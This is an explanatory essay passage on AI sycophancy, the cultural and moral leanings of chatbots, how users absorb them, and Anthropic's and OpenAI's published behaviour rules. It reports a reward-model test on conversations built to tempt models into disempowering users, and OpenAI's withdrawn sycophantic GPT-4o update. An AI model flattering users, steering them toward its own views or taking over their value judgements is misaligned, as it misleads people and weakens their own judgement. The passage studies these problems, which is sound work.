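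Reward models don't always favour what users like in the moment. *Who's in Charge?* tested one of Anthropic's reward models on conversations written by Claude to tempt a model into taking over people's judgement. The researchers started with 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 that did this most often in a trial run. They then generated 32 replies to each and had the reward model pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as replies chosen at random, so it gave little protection. It still did better than raw user ratings would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones.

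### Whose values the assistants carry

A chatbot that flatters users repeats their own views back to them, but many people ask about something on which they have no view yet. The model's own leanings then matter more. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues put questions from international values surveys to five of OpenAI's models and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, where people tend to be relatively accepting of homosexuality and of foreigners. Asking the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country brought them closer to that country's answers in 71–81% of cases. However, people who want advice on something like a daughter's marriage don't usually ask the model to do this.

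These models had the tolerant outlook that the optimists predicted, but not for the reason they gave, since nobody had calculated that tolerance would maximise wellbeing. The outlook presumably came from the models' training text and from the people who rated their replies and wrote their guidelines. With different text and different people, the same methods could have produced an intolerant assistant.

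Some evidence suggests that users adopt such leanings. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were more likely to take that side, both in the post and in a survey afterwards. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like that of Americans. However, the researchers in the first study had deliberately slanted the assistant, and the second study measured style and cultural detail more than moral belief. Neither study establishes that people who use the same assistant are converging in their moral views.

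Sycophancy has the opposite effect. An assistant that sided with each user would make both the ninety and the ten more sure of themselves, while one with a settled outlook would draw them all towards it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the user. A sixty-year-old man who says he disapproves of the ten will tend to get agreement. A thirteen-year-old girl who asks whether anything is wrong with them will get the model's default answer, at an age when people's views are still forming.

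In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that with 500 million weekly users in every culture, a single default can't suit everyone's preferences. Critics go further and argue that a developer's idea of tolerance can be partisan. In 2023, one objected to OpenAI's description of its safety work on GPT-4, which treated the stereotype that marriage is between a man and a woman as a bias to remove. The critic, who benefits directly from the legal recognition of same-sex marriage, thought this went beyond opposing intolerance. Most marriages are between men and women, the critic argued, and training a model to avoid saying so makes it less honest.

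The critic's example was the Amish, a Christian community in North America that shuns members for unrepentant gay sex but almost never encourages hatred. The critic thought any civilised society should tolerate the Amish, as long as everyone can move to a place that accepts same-sex marriage. A model that treats the Amish view as a defect to correct would be intolerant. The critic also feared that countries would race to build the most widely used AI if each saw the others' systems as a way of spreading foreign values.

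The distinction between strict tolerance and full acceptance is fair, and OpenAI's approach, as the critic describes it, leans towards acceptance. But the argument depends heavily on the right to leave. One reader replied that most people can't afford to move to another society, and that outsiders needn't tolerate a rule just because a majority wants to impose it on everyone else. A gay fifteen-year-old boy in an Amish family can't simply leave, and if he were shunned, he would lose nearly everyone he knows.

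It isn't neutral either to give a powerful AI a goal that almost everybody accepts, such as satisfying people's preferences, and let it work out the rest, as the critic would prefer. Someone would still have to decide whether to count people's preferences about how others live.

### The companies' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as what they want at the moment, and to avoid flattery and any reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and regards moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges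 could have a large effect on society. By default, Claude should not share its opinions on heated political questions.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid an assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda. On contested questions, the assistant should normally describe the main views fairly. The exceptions are settled facts and violations of fundamental human rights, and the assistant should plainly call such violations wrong. The Model Spec also discourages sycophancy and encourages the assistant to support people's relationships with others. But written rules have limited effect. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update it had to withdraw.

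Both companies treat wellbeing as one aim among several, and the aims can conflict. Suppose a father asks for help with a letter telling his gay son not to come home for Christmas. Concern for wellbeing, especially the son's, is a reason to talk him out of it, but respect for the father's autonomy is a reason to help, since it is his house. Asking how the son might feel on reading the letter gently steers the father, while polishing it without comment helps him act on a view he might have reconsidered.

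The father might also ask directly whether he is wrong, and researchers disagree about what a good answer is. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the good adviser tells people when they are in the wrong. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering them. In its tests, a direct answer to someone who hands over a value judgement counts as disempowering, and a good reply might turn the question back to the person's own values. But if the assistant only asks the father what matters to him, he may well take that as approval, as people often did with the neutral replies that Cheng and colleagues studied.

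The assistant could instead describe how the son is likely to see the letter, give the strongest reasons on each side and leave the decision to the father. This would include what the flattering replies tended to leave out. The father might still prefer an assistant that agreed with him, and if enough users gave higher ratings to replies that agreed with them, training on those ratings would gradually make the careful answer rarer.
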